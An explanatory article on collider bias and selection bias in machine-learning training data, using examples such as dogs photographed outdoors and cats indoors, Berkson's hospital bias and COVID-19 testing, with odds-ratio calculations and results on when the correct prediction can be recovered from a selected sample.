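# Collider bias and selection bias in training data

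## Training samples, deployment and the two signals in an image

Collider bias is a correlation between two variables that appears in a sample because both influenced which cases were included. The two may be unrelated in the wider population. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that epidemiologists have recognised one version for decades, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can show a negative association among hospital patients. Collider bias is a form of selection bias, which is any systematic difference between a sample and the population of interest that results from how the cases were chosen.

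The problem arises in machine learning because people choose the training data, deciding what to photograph, which patients to enrol or which web pages to keep. A program trained on that data may come to depend on a correlation that the selection created, and then fail on cases that were not selected in the same way.

### What a classifier learns from its sample

A classifier is a program that takes in a case and returns a category. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a cat detector that learns from many pictures of cats and dogs. The correct category for a picture is called its label, and a person usually supplies the labels for training pictures. The detector receives a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels as 120,000 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. It outputs a single number that is large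 and positive for a cat, large and negative for a dog, and close to zero when the detector cannot distinguish the two.

The program's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. In a deep neural network, the kind of classifier discussed in most of this literature, they control a long sequence of transformations of the picture. A loss function measures how badly the output misses the label, and training searches for parameter values that make the average loss small. The usual method is gradient descent, which at each step calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved by a small amount, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

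Write x for a picture, y for its label, f for the classifier and ℓ for the loss. Over n training examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developer wants to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases the classifier will meet. Minimising the empirical risk is a sensible way to do this if the training examples are independent random draws from the same distribution as the later cases. The standard abbreviation for this assumption is i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed". A distribution specifies how probable each combination of picture and label is. The i.i.d. assumption matters a great deal because the loss contains no term for why a pattern holds. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, minimising the pooled loss exploits all the correlations in the training distribution,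 whether lasting or accidental.

### The selection variable

In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) expressed the failure of this assumption in a notation that later work still uses. Each case in the population has a picture x, a label y and a selection variable s, which is 1 if the case enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. The developer sees only the cases with s=1. Zadrozny's examples come from medicine and ecology. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so the patients whose side effects are on record are not a random sample of patients. Field biologists can reach some regions more easily than others, so records of where a species lives are denser in those regions.

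Two distributions follow from the notation. The training distribution is P(x, y | s=1), the probability of each picture and label among selected cases. The deployment distribution is P(x, y), the same probability with selection left out. (Writing it this way supposes that the classifier will work on the population from which the sample came. A new camera or a change of season after training is a separate difficulty.) Elementary probability connects the two:

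P(x, y | s=1) = P(x, y) × P(s=1 | x, y) / P(s=1).

The fraction at the end is the chance that a particular kind of case enters the dataset, divided by the average chance. If it equals 2, that kind of case is twice as common in training as in the world, and if it equals 0, the case never appears in training. The distributions agree only if the fraction is always 1, meaning every kind of case had the same chance of selection. Otherwise training minimises the expected loss given s=1, and the developer gets a good classifier for the selected cases.

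Testing on held-out data does not expose the gap. Developers routinely split their data at random, train a classifier on one part and evaluate it on the rest, the test set. This guards against overfitting, in which a classifier fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones, but not against selection. Every picture in the test set also has s=1, so test accuracy estimates accuracy under P(x, y | s=1), and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

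Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with drawings of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A small three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would have meant shape, but nothing in the training data indicated this, and no test on pictures with the same arrangement can distinguish the three rules.

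*Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, describes a similar commercial case, involving a startup its authors had once advised. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from sick patients was fairly easy to get, but blood from healthy men was not, so the company asked students on a university campus to donate. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. It would also have scored well on held-out samples, because the healthy donors in those samples would have been students too.

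### Dogs on walks, cats on sofas

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020), a paper on correcting collider bias in neural networks, begins with the toy problem of telling dogs from cats in photographs. People photograph their dogs outside and their cats at home. But both animals go indoors and outdoors, and the classifier may have to recognise them in either place. Owners select the images informally, by choosing when to take a photograph. Darlow and colleagues compare this to rejection sampling, which generates candidates and discards some of them. Here, the discarded candidates are the photographs that owners could have taken but did not.

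Each picture in this dataset contains two kinds of information that help to predict the label. The causal signal is the part of the input that determines the label, here the animal's appearance, such as its muzzle, ears and build. The confounding signal is a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training sample but does not determine it, here the grass or the upholstery. As Darlow and colleagues use the term, the confounding signal is also easier to learn than the causal one. That is an empirical claim about networks and is better kept out of the definition, because a background could correlate perfectly with the label and still be hard to learn.

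Suppose that 95% of the cats in the sample are indoors and 95% of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier that uses only the background will be 95% accurate on the training images and about 95% accurate on a random test split. If it is deployed where each animal is equally likely to be indoors or outdoors, its accuracy will fall to 50%, which is chance level.

Researchers have built versions of this problem from real photographs. *MetaShift* (2022), a collection of pictures sorted by the context in which each object appears, includes a cat-and-dog task with 1,700 training images. Most show indoor cats or outdoor dogs, and the experimenters vary the size of the minority, outdoor cats and indoor dogs, while keeping the total fixed. The test set of 576 images is balanced, unlike one that a random split would have produced. *HSFM* (2026) describes a harder version built from the same material. Its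 training set has 231 cats on sofas, 380 cats on beds, 145 dogs on benches and 367 dogs on bikes, so the two animals never share a setting. The test pictures show both animals with shelves, a background absent from training.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out MetaShift because manual inspection of the cat and dog pictures revealed multiple wrong labels, including images that contained neither the animal nor the object claimed. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, a 2026 paper on how backgrounds change the accuracy of image classifiers, found that the effect was near zero for dogs on every background and strongest for airplanes. Its dog label combines 118 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and so covers far more variety than a few hundred pictures of dogs on bikes. The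 toy problem is therefore useful for understanding the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to how often the mechanism causes errors.

### Reading a causal graph

Whether a correlation will hold outside the sample depends on what produced it, and a causal graph shows one possible explanation. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first causes the second, in the sense that changing the first would change the second. The arrows never form a loop. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a graph as a picture of the data-generating process, the process that gave the variables their values in the data. A missing arrow is also an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

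Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) use dental examples in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* to illustrate two patterns that matter for selection. In an imaginary study, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealthier and better educated people tend to own more books and get more dental care, so social position is a common cause, with one arrow to bookshelves and another to gum disease. A common cause makes its effects correlated in the population at large, which is why bookshelves are associated with healthier gums even though they do not protect them.

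The other pattern is the common effect, or collider, where two arrows meet. For example, poor plaque control and a faulty immune response both cause gum disease. The two causes need not be associated in the whole population. But if a study includes only people with gum disease, those with excellent plaque control are much more likely to have a faulty immune response, because something else must have caused their disease. Statisticians call this restriction conditioning on the collider. It creates an association between two causes that don't influence each other.

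The dog-and-cat problem needs five nodes. Let z1 be the animal and z2 the setting; x is the image, y the label and s the selection variable, as before. The arrows are

z1 → y, z1 → x ← z2, z1 → s ← z2.

The animal determines the label. The animal and setting together produce the image, so x contains information about both. They also both affect whether someone takes the photograph and keeps it, so s is a common effect of z1 and z2. The image is a common effect too, but it varies across training examples, whereas s equals 1 for all of them. Training on the dataset therefore means conditioning on s, which makes animal and setting correlated in the sample even though there is no arrow between them. The size of the correlation depends on the selection probabilities.

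The missing arrow from z1 to z2 is the most debatable feature of the graph. If dogs spend more of their lives outdoors than cats, the arrow should be there, and part of the correlation would exist in the population and persist in deployment. Geirhos and colleagues observe that many misleading cues arise naturally in this way, as when grazing cows mostly stand on grass. Darlow and colleagues leave the arrow out of their diagram, but describe the two variables as independent only "for the most part" in the test scenario. In a real photo collection, the correlation probably comes from both the population and the selection of photos, and the pictures alone do not show how much comes from each.

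Other papers distinguish between core and spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the pair formally: during training the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries none. This distinction is close to, but not the same as, the one between causal and confounding signals. The graph has no arrow from z2 to y, so the label depends on the animal alone, and a classifier that could identify the animal perfectly from the image would gain nothing from the sofa, even on the training sample. The sofa adds information only when blur, distance or a bad angle makes the animal hard to identify. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses a looser definition that fits the toy problem as it stands, in which a spurious feature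 predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it.

The word "confounding" is even more misleading. To a statistician, a confounder is a common cause of the two variables under study, as social position is for bookshelves and gum disease. (Bashir and colleagues note a more exact definition, by which a confounder is a member of a minimal set of variables that is enough to remove the bias when the analyst adjusts for the set.) The sofa is not a confounder in this sense, because it does not cause the label or make the animal a cat. Darlow and colleagues nevertheless call the background colour "a strong confounder", and a reader who takes the phrase in its statistical sense will look for the wrong remedy. Failing to condition on a confounder can bias an analysis, and so can conditioning on a collider. The bookshelf study found a misleading association even though its data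 were representative of the entire population. By contrast, if the graph is right, a random sample of all cats and dogs in all their settings would show no correlation between animal and setting beyond chance.

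## How selecting on a common effect creates a correlation

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Neither coin influences the other, and over many tosses each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. But someone who looks at the coins only after hearing the bell never sees two tails. If one coin shows tails, the other must show heads, whereas if one shows heads, the other is equally likely to show either. The coins are therefore correlated among the tosses where the bell rang, even though they are independent across all tosses.

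Collider bias has an exact definition in the notation of the dog-and-cat graph. The variables z1 and z2 are independent in the population, so that P(z1, z2) = P(z1) × P(z2). Both are causes of the selection variable s. Among the selected cases they are dependent:

P(z1, z2 | s=1) ≠ P(z1 | s=1) × P(z2 | s=1).

For the coins, s=1 means that the bell rang. In those tosses, each coin shows heads two thirds of the time. If the coins were independent given s=1, both would show heads in four ninths of those tosses (2/3 × 2/3), but they do so in only one third.

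Most of the theory comes from epidemiology. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) argues that volunteer bias, healthy-worker bias, nonresponse bias and several other separately named problems all arise from conditioning on a common effect. It proposes reserving the term "selection bias" for that structure. The broader meaning of the term is still useful, because a sample can contain too many dogs without any correlation between dogs and grass.

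### Berkson's hospital patients

The hospital example, from *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946), involves two unrelated diseases that both affect the chance of admission. The effect is often called Berkson's bias or Berkson's paradox.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) reworks two of Berkson's examples. In one, a population of 10 million includes 100,000 people with diabetes and 300,000 with cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The diseases are unrelated, so 3% of people have cholecystitis whether or not they have diabetes. The hospital admits 0.93% of people with both diseases, 0.56% of those with diabetes alone, 0.45% of those with cholecystitis alone and 0.41% of those with neither. Among the admitted patients, 28 of the 576 with diabetes have cholecystitis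 (4.9%), compared with 1,326 of the 40,362 without diabetes (3.3%). A researcher with only the hospital's records would find that diabetics were more prone to cholecystitis.

Different admission rates reverse the finding. Suppose the hospital admits 10.2% of people with both diseases, 5.5% with diabetes alone, 3% with cholecystitis alone and 0.5% with neither. In the same population, about 5% of hospital patients with diabetes would have cholecystitis, compared with about 16% of those without diabetes. As in the bell example, a patient without diabetes is in hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is a common one.

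These are worked examples, and for a long time little else supported the argument. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown with empirical data that the bias was important, so they used data from household surveys of health-care use. Statisticians did use the argument to challenge published claims. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's memoir, describes a prominent professor who reported from autopsies that people with hardened arteries had less cancer. The statistician and a physician colleague used a small numerical example to show that different risks of dying could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. This made the autopsy finding unreliable as evidence, though it did not prove that selection was the cause.

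### The odds-ratio rule

The size and direction of the effect follow from four inclusion probabilities, one for each combination of animal and setting. Let z1 be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let z2 be 1 outdoors and 0 indoors. Let sᵢⱼ be the probability that a possible photograph with z1=i and z2=j enters the dataset. For example, s₁₀ is the probability for a photograph of a dog indoors.

The usual measure of association here is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds ratio is the odds that a dog is outdoors divided by the odds that a cat is outdoors. It equals 1 if animal and setting are unrelated, exceeds 1 if dogs are outdoors more often than cats, and is below 1 if they are outdoors less often.

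Let p be the share of dogs in the population and q the share of outdoor scenes. Because animal and setting are independent, the four combinations have probabilities pq, p(1−q), (1−p)q and (1−p)(1−q). Selection multiplies each of these by its own inclusion probability and then divides all four by the same total, P(s=1). The odds ratio in the sample is therefore

[pq s₁₁ × (1−p)(1−q) s₀₀] / [p(1−q) s₁₀ × (1−p)q s₀₁] = (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁).

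The population terms cancel, leaving only the inclusion probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues give this formula and corresponding ones for other measures of association, which do depend on how common each variable is.

If a curator keeps one photograph in a thousand instead of one in ten, but in the same proportions, the odds ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if the curator balances the classes by discarding cats at random, because this multiplies s₀₁ and s₀₀ by the same factor. If animal and setting were already correlated in the population, the formula gives the factor by which selection multiplies the existing odds ratio. For example, if dogs spend more time outdoors than cats and the population odds ratio is 3, selection with a factor of 81 would raise it to 243.

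### Three ways of choosing photographs

Suppose owners photograph 90% of scenes with a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, and 10% of scenes with a dog indoors or a cat outdoors. The odds ratio is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. If there were 1,000 scenes of each kind, the dataset would have 900 dogs outdoors, 100 dogs indoors, 100 cats outdoors and 900 cats indoors.

Now suppose that a website includes dogs at twice the rate of cats, whatever the setting, and outdoor pictures at twice the rate of indoor ones, whatever the animal. The inclusion rates could be 0.4 for outdoor dogs, 0.2 for indoor dogs and outdoor cats, and 0.1 for indoor cats, which gives an odds ratio of (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1. Two thirds of the dogs in the dataset are outdoors, and so are two thirds of the cats. The dataset overstates how often animals are outdoors, but animal and setting are uncorrelated in it, even though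 selection depended on both.

The result is different if the website adds points for each feature. If every picture has a 10% chance of acceptance, a dog adds 40 percentage points and an outdoor scene adds another 40, the acceptance rates are 0.9 for outdoor dogs, 0.5 for indoor dogs and outdoor cats, and 0.1 for indoor cats. The odds ratio is then (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. About 64% of the accepted dogs are outdoors, against 83% of the accepted cats, because a cat picture has little chance of acceptance without the points for an outdoor scene.

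| Selection process | s₁₁ | s₁₀ | s₀₁ | s₀₀ | Odds ratio in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on walks, cats at home | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81 |
| Separate preferences for dogs and outdoor scenes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Points for dogs and for outdoor scenes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Hospital with low admission rates (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.0093 | 0.0056 | 0.0045 | 0.0041 | 1.5 |
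| Hospital with higher admission rates (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.31 |

In the hospital rows, z1 is diabetes and z2 is cholecystitis.

According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020), two causes of selection become positively associated in the sample if their joint effect is greater than the product of their separate effects (supra-multiplicative), become negatively associated if it is smaller (sub-multiplicative), and stay unassociated if the two are equal (multiplicative). The test compares s₁₁/s₀₀ with (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀). With separate preferences, dogs outdoors are four times as likely to be selected as cats indoors, which equals 2 × 2, so there is no association. With points, they are nine times as likely, which is less than 5 × 5, so the association is negative.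 For the walks and sofas, the joint ratio is 1 and the product of the separate ratios is 1/81, so the association is positive.

The causal graph is the same in all these examples, so it cannot show which result to expect. Hernán and colleagues make this point by contrasting two mechanisms. If either cause is enough to get a case selected, the causes tend to be negatively associated in the sample, as with the bell. If they work only in combination, the association tends to be positive. (Some cases must also get in by another route. Otherwise every selected case has both causes, and nothing is left to correlate.)

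Replacing each selection rate with one minus that rate gives the odds ratio among the photographs left out. For the walks and sofas it is 1/81, the reciprocal of the sample's. For the separate preferences it is 0.84, so even there the rejected photographs show a weak association. Hernán and colleagues explain that conditioning on a common effect always creates an association between independent causes in at least one of the two groups.

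Comparing simple totals with the population would not reveal the walks-and-sofas problem. If the population has equal numbers of each scene, the final dataset also has as many dogs as cats and as many outdoor pictures as indoor ones. Griffith and colleagues recommend comparing a sample's averages with those of its target population, but they warn that checking one variable at a time can miss selection that depends on an interaction between variables.

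### Selection further along the graph

A curator can produce the same bias by selecting on a descendant of the collider, which is a variable that the collider causes, directly or indirectly. In one example from Hernán and colleagues, a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and a diagnosis of heart disease leads to treatment with a diuretic. The variant and smoking will be associated in a study restricted to people on the diuretic, because taking the drug is a descendant of heart disease. Such a restriction can look harmless. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes a team that studies kidney disease and heart attacks and limits its literature search to clinically useful journals. Those journals are more likely to publish research on people in medical care, and both conditions bring people into care.

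The odds-ratio rule still applies when the inclusion rates are calculated over the whole route into the dataset. Suppose that owners post the four kinds of photograph online with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A collector who takes a random half of the posted pictures halves all four rates, so the odds ratio remains 81. If the collector also gets a tenth of the unposted pictures by writing to owners, the rates become 0.46, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.46, and the odds ratio falls to about 11. But an extra route does not always help. Under the separate preferences, it changes the rates to 0.26, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.14, which raises the odds ratio from 1 to 1.12.

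M-bias is a less direct version, named after the shape of its graph. Neither variable of interest affects selection, but each shares a cause with it. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of exercise and heart disease among firefighters, in which exercise has no effect on the disease. A taste for physical activity makes people more likely to exercise and to become firefighters. Parents' social position affects whether people become firefighters and, through childhood diet, whether they develop heart disease. Restricting the study to firefighters creates a correlation between the taste for activity and parents' social position, and therefore between exercise and heart disease.

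The same could happen with photographs if a website accepted pictures based only on their sharpness and the owner's record of past submissions. Rural owners might keep more dogs and submit more often, and sunny weather might lead to both more outdoor scenes and sharper pictures. Animal and setting could then become correlated among the accepted pictures, even though the site's staff considered neither.

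The longer path weakens the association. Nguyen and colleagues show that the covariance between the two variables, which measures how far they vary together, equals the covariance between their hidden causes multiplied by the effect of each cause on its own variable. If each hidden cause is equally likely to be present or absent, and the inclusion rates are those from the walks-and-sofas example, the causes have a correlation of 0.8 in the sample. If each cause also raises the chance of its own variable from 25% to 75%, an effect of 0.5, the correlation between the variables is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The odds ratio drops from 81 for the hidden causes to 2.25 for the variables.

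Munafò and colleagues looked for such an indirect association in a real study that recruited pregnant women in south-west England in the early 1990s. A later sub-study included 1,018 mother-and-child pairs with DNA samples from several ages. Smokers were less likely to be included, and mothers with degrees were more likely. In the main study, having a degree was unrelated to a genetic score that predicts smoking, with an odds ratio of 1.01 per standard deviation of the score. In the sub-study, the odds ratio was 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.41. The interval only just excludes 1, so the association could be due to chance. But a positive association is expected when two variables push selection in opposite directions, and the odds ratio between smoking itself and having a degree also rose, from 0.45 in the main study to 0.61 in the sub-study.

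### Health workers and COVID-19 tests

Griffith and colleagues examine the hypothesis that health workers suffer more severe COVID-19 because their work exposes them to more of the virus. The target population is all adults, but early in the pandemic researchers often had data only on people who had taken a test, because they could be sure someone was infected only if that person tested positive.

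Until late April 2020, COVID-19 tests in the UK went mainly to frontline health workers and to members of the public whose symptoms were bad enough for hospital. Health workers could therefore enter the data with mild or severe disease, while other people generally entered only with severe disease. Within the sample, health workers appear to have milder COVID-19 than other people, even if the hypothesis is right and their disease is worse on average.

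The odds-ratio rule shows how large the distortion can be. Let z1 be health work and z2 severe disease. Under the strict testing policy, the four inclusion rates are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the sample odds ratio is 0 because everyone in the sample who is not a health worker is severely ill. A less absolute policy might test 90% of health workers with severe disease, 50% of those with mild disease, 80% of other people with severe disease and 2% of other people with mild disease. The factor is (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.045. If health work actually tripled the odds of severe disease, the sample would show an odds ratio of about 0.14, and the job would look strongly protective.

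Testing depended on much more than occupation and symptoms. Griffith and colleagues examined UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, when 1,410 participants had test data. They found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics were associated with having taken a test, including measures of frailty, medication, air pollution, diet and genetic ancestry. This is evidence of heavy selection on many traits, but it doesn't establish how much bias resulted, because that also depends on how each trait combined with infection to affect testing.

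Findings about ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, varied with the sample. Users of a UK symptom-tracking app who took these drugs were twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms. An earlier, smaller release of the data gave an odds ratio above 4. Among users who had been tested for COVID-19, the drugs seemed mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think differences in selection are the simplest explanation. The app's researchers had also found that non-random sampling was enough to explain the association.

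### How large the bias is likely to be

Epidemiologists have long disagreed about whether collider bias matters much in practice. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can be as large as the bias from a confounder when both variables of interest affect the collider directly, and that less direct structures generally produce less bias. The paper reports that M-bias, one of these less direct structures, typically distorts an estimate by under 5%, rising to between 10% and 25% if the causes interact or are very common.

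They also calculate an upper limit for an intermediate structure, in which an exposure affects selection directly and the outcome merely shares a cause with selection. The calculation uses risk ratios. A risk ratio of 4 means that something is four times as likely when the shared cause is present. Let b be the risk ratio between the shared cause and the outcome, and c the one between the shared cause and selection. Each can differ between exposed people (subscript 1) and unexposed people (subscript 0). The ratio of the observed association to the true one cannot exceed the bounding factor:

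[b₁c₁ / (b₁ + c₁ − 1)] × [b₀c₀ / (b₀ + c₀ − 1)].

Banack and colleagues calculated the bounding factor for every combination of four whole-number risk ratios from 1 to 4. The largest was 5.2, with all four ratios at 4. If all four are 2, the factor is about 1.8. These are upper limits, and the actual bias may be much smaller. Larger risk ratios would raise the limit, and four ratios of 10 would give about 28.

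Simulations by Munafò and colleagues support the view that indirect bias is often small, but they also show that a small bias can mislead when the sample is large. They used a population of 9 million and a selected sample of about 500,000. A genetic score had no relation to an outcome, but the trait it predicted and the outcome both affected who took part. In one version with fairly strong selection, the false effect was only 0.006 of a standard deviation. The sample was so large that the 95% confidence interval still excluded the true value, zero, in all 100 runs.

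Griffith and colleagues reached a less reassuring result for a direct structure. They modelled a report that smoking seemed to protect against COVID-19, assuming that smoking had no effect and that smokers made up 27% of the population but 5% of the sample. Of the remaining combinations of selection rates they tried, 40% produced at least a twofold association in one direction or the other. That figure is a share of the combinations on a grid, not a probability, because nobody knew which combinations were realistic. But it shows that large false associations can arise without one finely tuned set of rates.

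Dataset curation can easily fall at the strong end of this range. Someone assembling pictures of dogs and cats has to select on the animal and often judges the setting at the same time. Both variables then affect selection directly, so the limits for M-bias and the intermediate structure do not apply. In the walks-and-sofas sample, a dog is nine times as likely as a cat to be outdoors, a larger ratio than the 5.2 in the epidemiological table.

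Interaction is also likely whenever people choose typical or clear examples. People who prefer pictures that look right for their category favour dogs on grass and cats on sofas, and this kind of selection pushes the odds ratio far above 1. A preference for outdoor pictures of every animal would not have this effect. Darlow and colleagues mention that even ImageNet contains images chosen for how clearly they represent their class.

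Very low inclusion rates affect the odds ratio more than high ones. Raising the rate for dogs outdoors and cats indoors from 0.9 to 1 increases the odds ratio from 81 to 100. Lowering the rate for the other two combinations from 0.1 to 0.01 increases it from 81 to 8,100, and if either of them never enters the dataset, the odds ratio is infinite. Medical studies rarely exclude a combination completely by accident, but a photographer who never thinks of taking the cat outside excludes outdoor cats without noticing.

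Successive stages of selection can compound the effect. For example, a picture may enter a dataset only if its owner takes it and posts it, a search engine returns it, and an annotator accepts it. The overall inclusion rate is the product of the rates at each stage, calculated among the pictures that passed the earlier stages, so the factors by which the stages change the odds ratio also multiply. Four stages that each triple the odds ratio together multiply it by 81. A stage that favours the unusual combinations has a factor below 1 and offsets some of this increase.

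The same odds ratio can correspond to different proportions in the finished dataset, depending on how common each setting is. If only 1% of the possible photographs were outdoor scenes, the walks-and-sofas rates would still give an odds ratio of 81, but about 8% of the dogs and 0.1% of the cats would be outdoors, compared with 90% and 10% when the settings are equally common.

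## When selection changes the correct prediction

A sample in which animal and setting are correlated does not always mislead. A classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture. If selection leaves that probability unchanged, the best classifier for the sample is also the best one for deployment. Bayes' rule shows when this happens. For any picture x,

odds of dog in the sample = odds of dog in the population × P(s=1 | x, dog) / P(s=1 | x, cat).

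The fraction is the chance that the picture enters the dataset if the animal is a dog, divided by the chance if it is a cat. It equals 1 if, for a given picture, the animal's identity makes no further difference to selection.

### What the selection variable depends on

Suppose a script discards pictures based only on how dark they are. Then s depends only on the input, and the fraction is 1 for every picture. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because only the distribution of the covariates, or input variables, changes. Dive into Deep Learning describes it as the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then must classify cartoons of them. The classifier may well mislabel the cartoons, but only because its training data contained none.

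If a website keeps all its dog pictures but discards half of its cat pictures at random, the selection probability s depends only on the label, which is label shift. The ratio of s for dogs to s for cats is 2 for every picture, so a picture that is equally likely to show either animal in the population has a two-thirds chance of showing a dog in the sample. The sampled pictures of each animal are still representative of that animal's pictures in the population. A developer who knows the true proportions of cats and dogs can correct every prediction by halving the predicted odds of a dog.

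Collider selection depends on both the animal and something else. With the inclusion rates for dogs on walks and cats at home, the fraction is 9 for plainly outdoor pictures and 1/9 for plainly indoor ones, so no single adjustment to the odds can correct both.

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey sorts the differences between training and deployment data into six types. Two are simple covariate shift and prior probability shift, his name for label shift. The third is sample selection bias, in which an unknown process has rejected some of the cases. The other three are imbalanced data, where developers deliberately change the class proportions; domain shift, where the measurement changes, as with a new camera; and source component shift, where the data come from several sources whose shares change. The types overlap.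 For example, a rejection process that depends only on the input also produces covariate shift. It is therefore more useful to ask what the process depends on than which type it belongs to.

Suppose an automatic filter examines only the pixels, and keeps 90% of the pictures that look like a dog on grass or a cat on a sofa but only 10% of the rest. Animal and setting will be strongly correlated among the pictures it keeps, but P(y | x) won't change, because s depends only on x. Pet owners, however, know which animal is in a blurred picture. If they post it more readily when the animal is a dog, selection depends on information about the label that the pixels don't contain, so P(y | x) changes.

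### The recoverability theorem

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) showed in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that, using only the selected sample and a causal graph that includes s, P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if y is independent of s given x. "Recoverable" means that any two populations that fit the graph and would produce the same selected data must also have the same P(y | x).

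One direction of the proof is immediate, since independence means that P(y | x, s=1) equals P(y | x). The other holds because, whenever the graph does not guarantee the independence, two populations exist that produce identical samples but have different correct answers. The simplest case is selection on the label alone. If a population is half dogs and half cats, whatever the input, and a website accepts 90% of dogs and 10% of cats, then 90% of the accepted animals will be dogs. A population with 90% dogs and a website that accepts pictures at random would produce the same data. Neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm can distinguish the two. Letting the setting also influence selection does not help, because the graph would still allow that influence to be zero.

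Outside data can help correct for selection. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, describe a bank that wants to relate income to default but can observe repayment only on the loans it issued. Suppose half of its low-income applicants are careful spenders, of whom 5% would default, and half are heavy spenders, of whom 25% would. The default rate across all low-income applicants would be 15%. If the bank lends to 80% of the careful spenders and 20% of the heavy spenders, the default rate among its low-income borrowers is 9%.

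The bank's records are still correct for each kind of spender, provided that its decisions depended on nothing else related to default. The applications, including those it refused, show how common each kind is. Combining the two gives (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 25%) = 15%. This is an instance of a second result by Bareinboim and colleagues. If y is independent of s given x and some further variables c, then

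P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, s=1) × P(c | x),

where the sum is over the values of c. The first factor comes from the selected sample and the second from the whole population.

### Clear and ambiguous photographs

In the dog-and-cat graph, the animal affects both the label y and selection s, and the image is not on the path between them. Conditioning on the image therefore does not make y independent of s, and the theorem implies that P(y | x) cannot be recovered from the graph and the sample alone. The theorem does not rule out recovery under extra assumptions, such as that the picture is clear.

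If the image fully shows both the animal and the setting, then x contains everything relevant that s depends on, so selection on a collider becomes covariate shift. A picture that clearly shows a cat on grass has the label "cat" in both the sample and deployment, even if such pictures are rare in the sample. The developer's only problem is coverage, because some kinds of picture are scarce or absent in the sample.

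Ambiguity changes this. Consider an outdoor picture in which a bush hides most of the animal. Suppose that what remains visible is four times as likely for a cat as for a dog, and that all four combinations of animal and setting are equally common in deployment. In the walks-and-sofas sample, dogs outnumber cats nine to one outdoors. The odds of a dog are

- in the sample, 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, a probability of 69%;
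- in deployment, 1 × 1/4 = 1/4, a probability of 20%.

A classifier with the lowest possible expected loss on the sample would call this animal a dog, and in deployment it would be wrong on four out of five such pictures. If the same partly hidden animal were indoors, the sample odds would be 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, and the classifier would give a probability of just under 3% for a dog, although the correct probability in deployment would still be 20%.

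If the animal is in full view and its appearance favours a cat by 999 to 1, the sample answer is a 0.9% chance of a dog and the deployment answer is 0.1%. The odds of a dog are still nine times too high in the sample answer, but the prediction is "cat" either way. For outdoor pictures, the predictions differ only when the appearance favours a cat by less than 9 to 1.

The effect on accuracy can be large if many pictures are unclear. Suppose that in every picture the visible part of the animal points to the right species 80% of the time. The best rule for the sample then uses only the setting, which is stronger evidence. That rule is right for 90% of the sample but only 50% of deployment cases, whereas a rule based on appearance would be right for 80% of both. If appearance is right 99.9% of the time, the best rule for the sample follows appearance and loses no accuracy in deployment.

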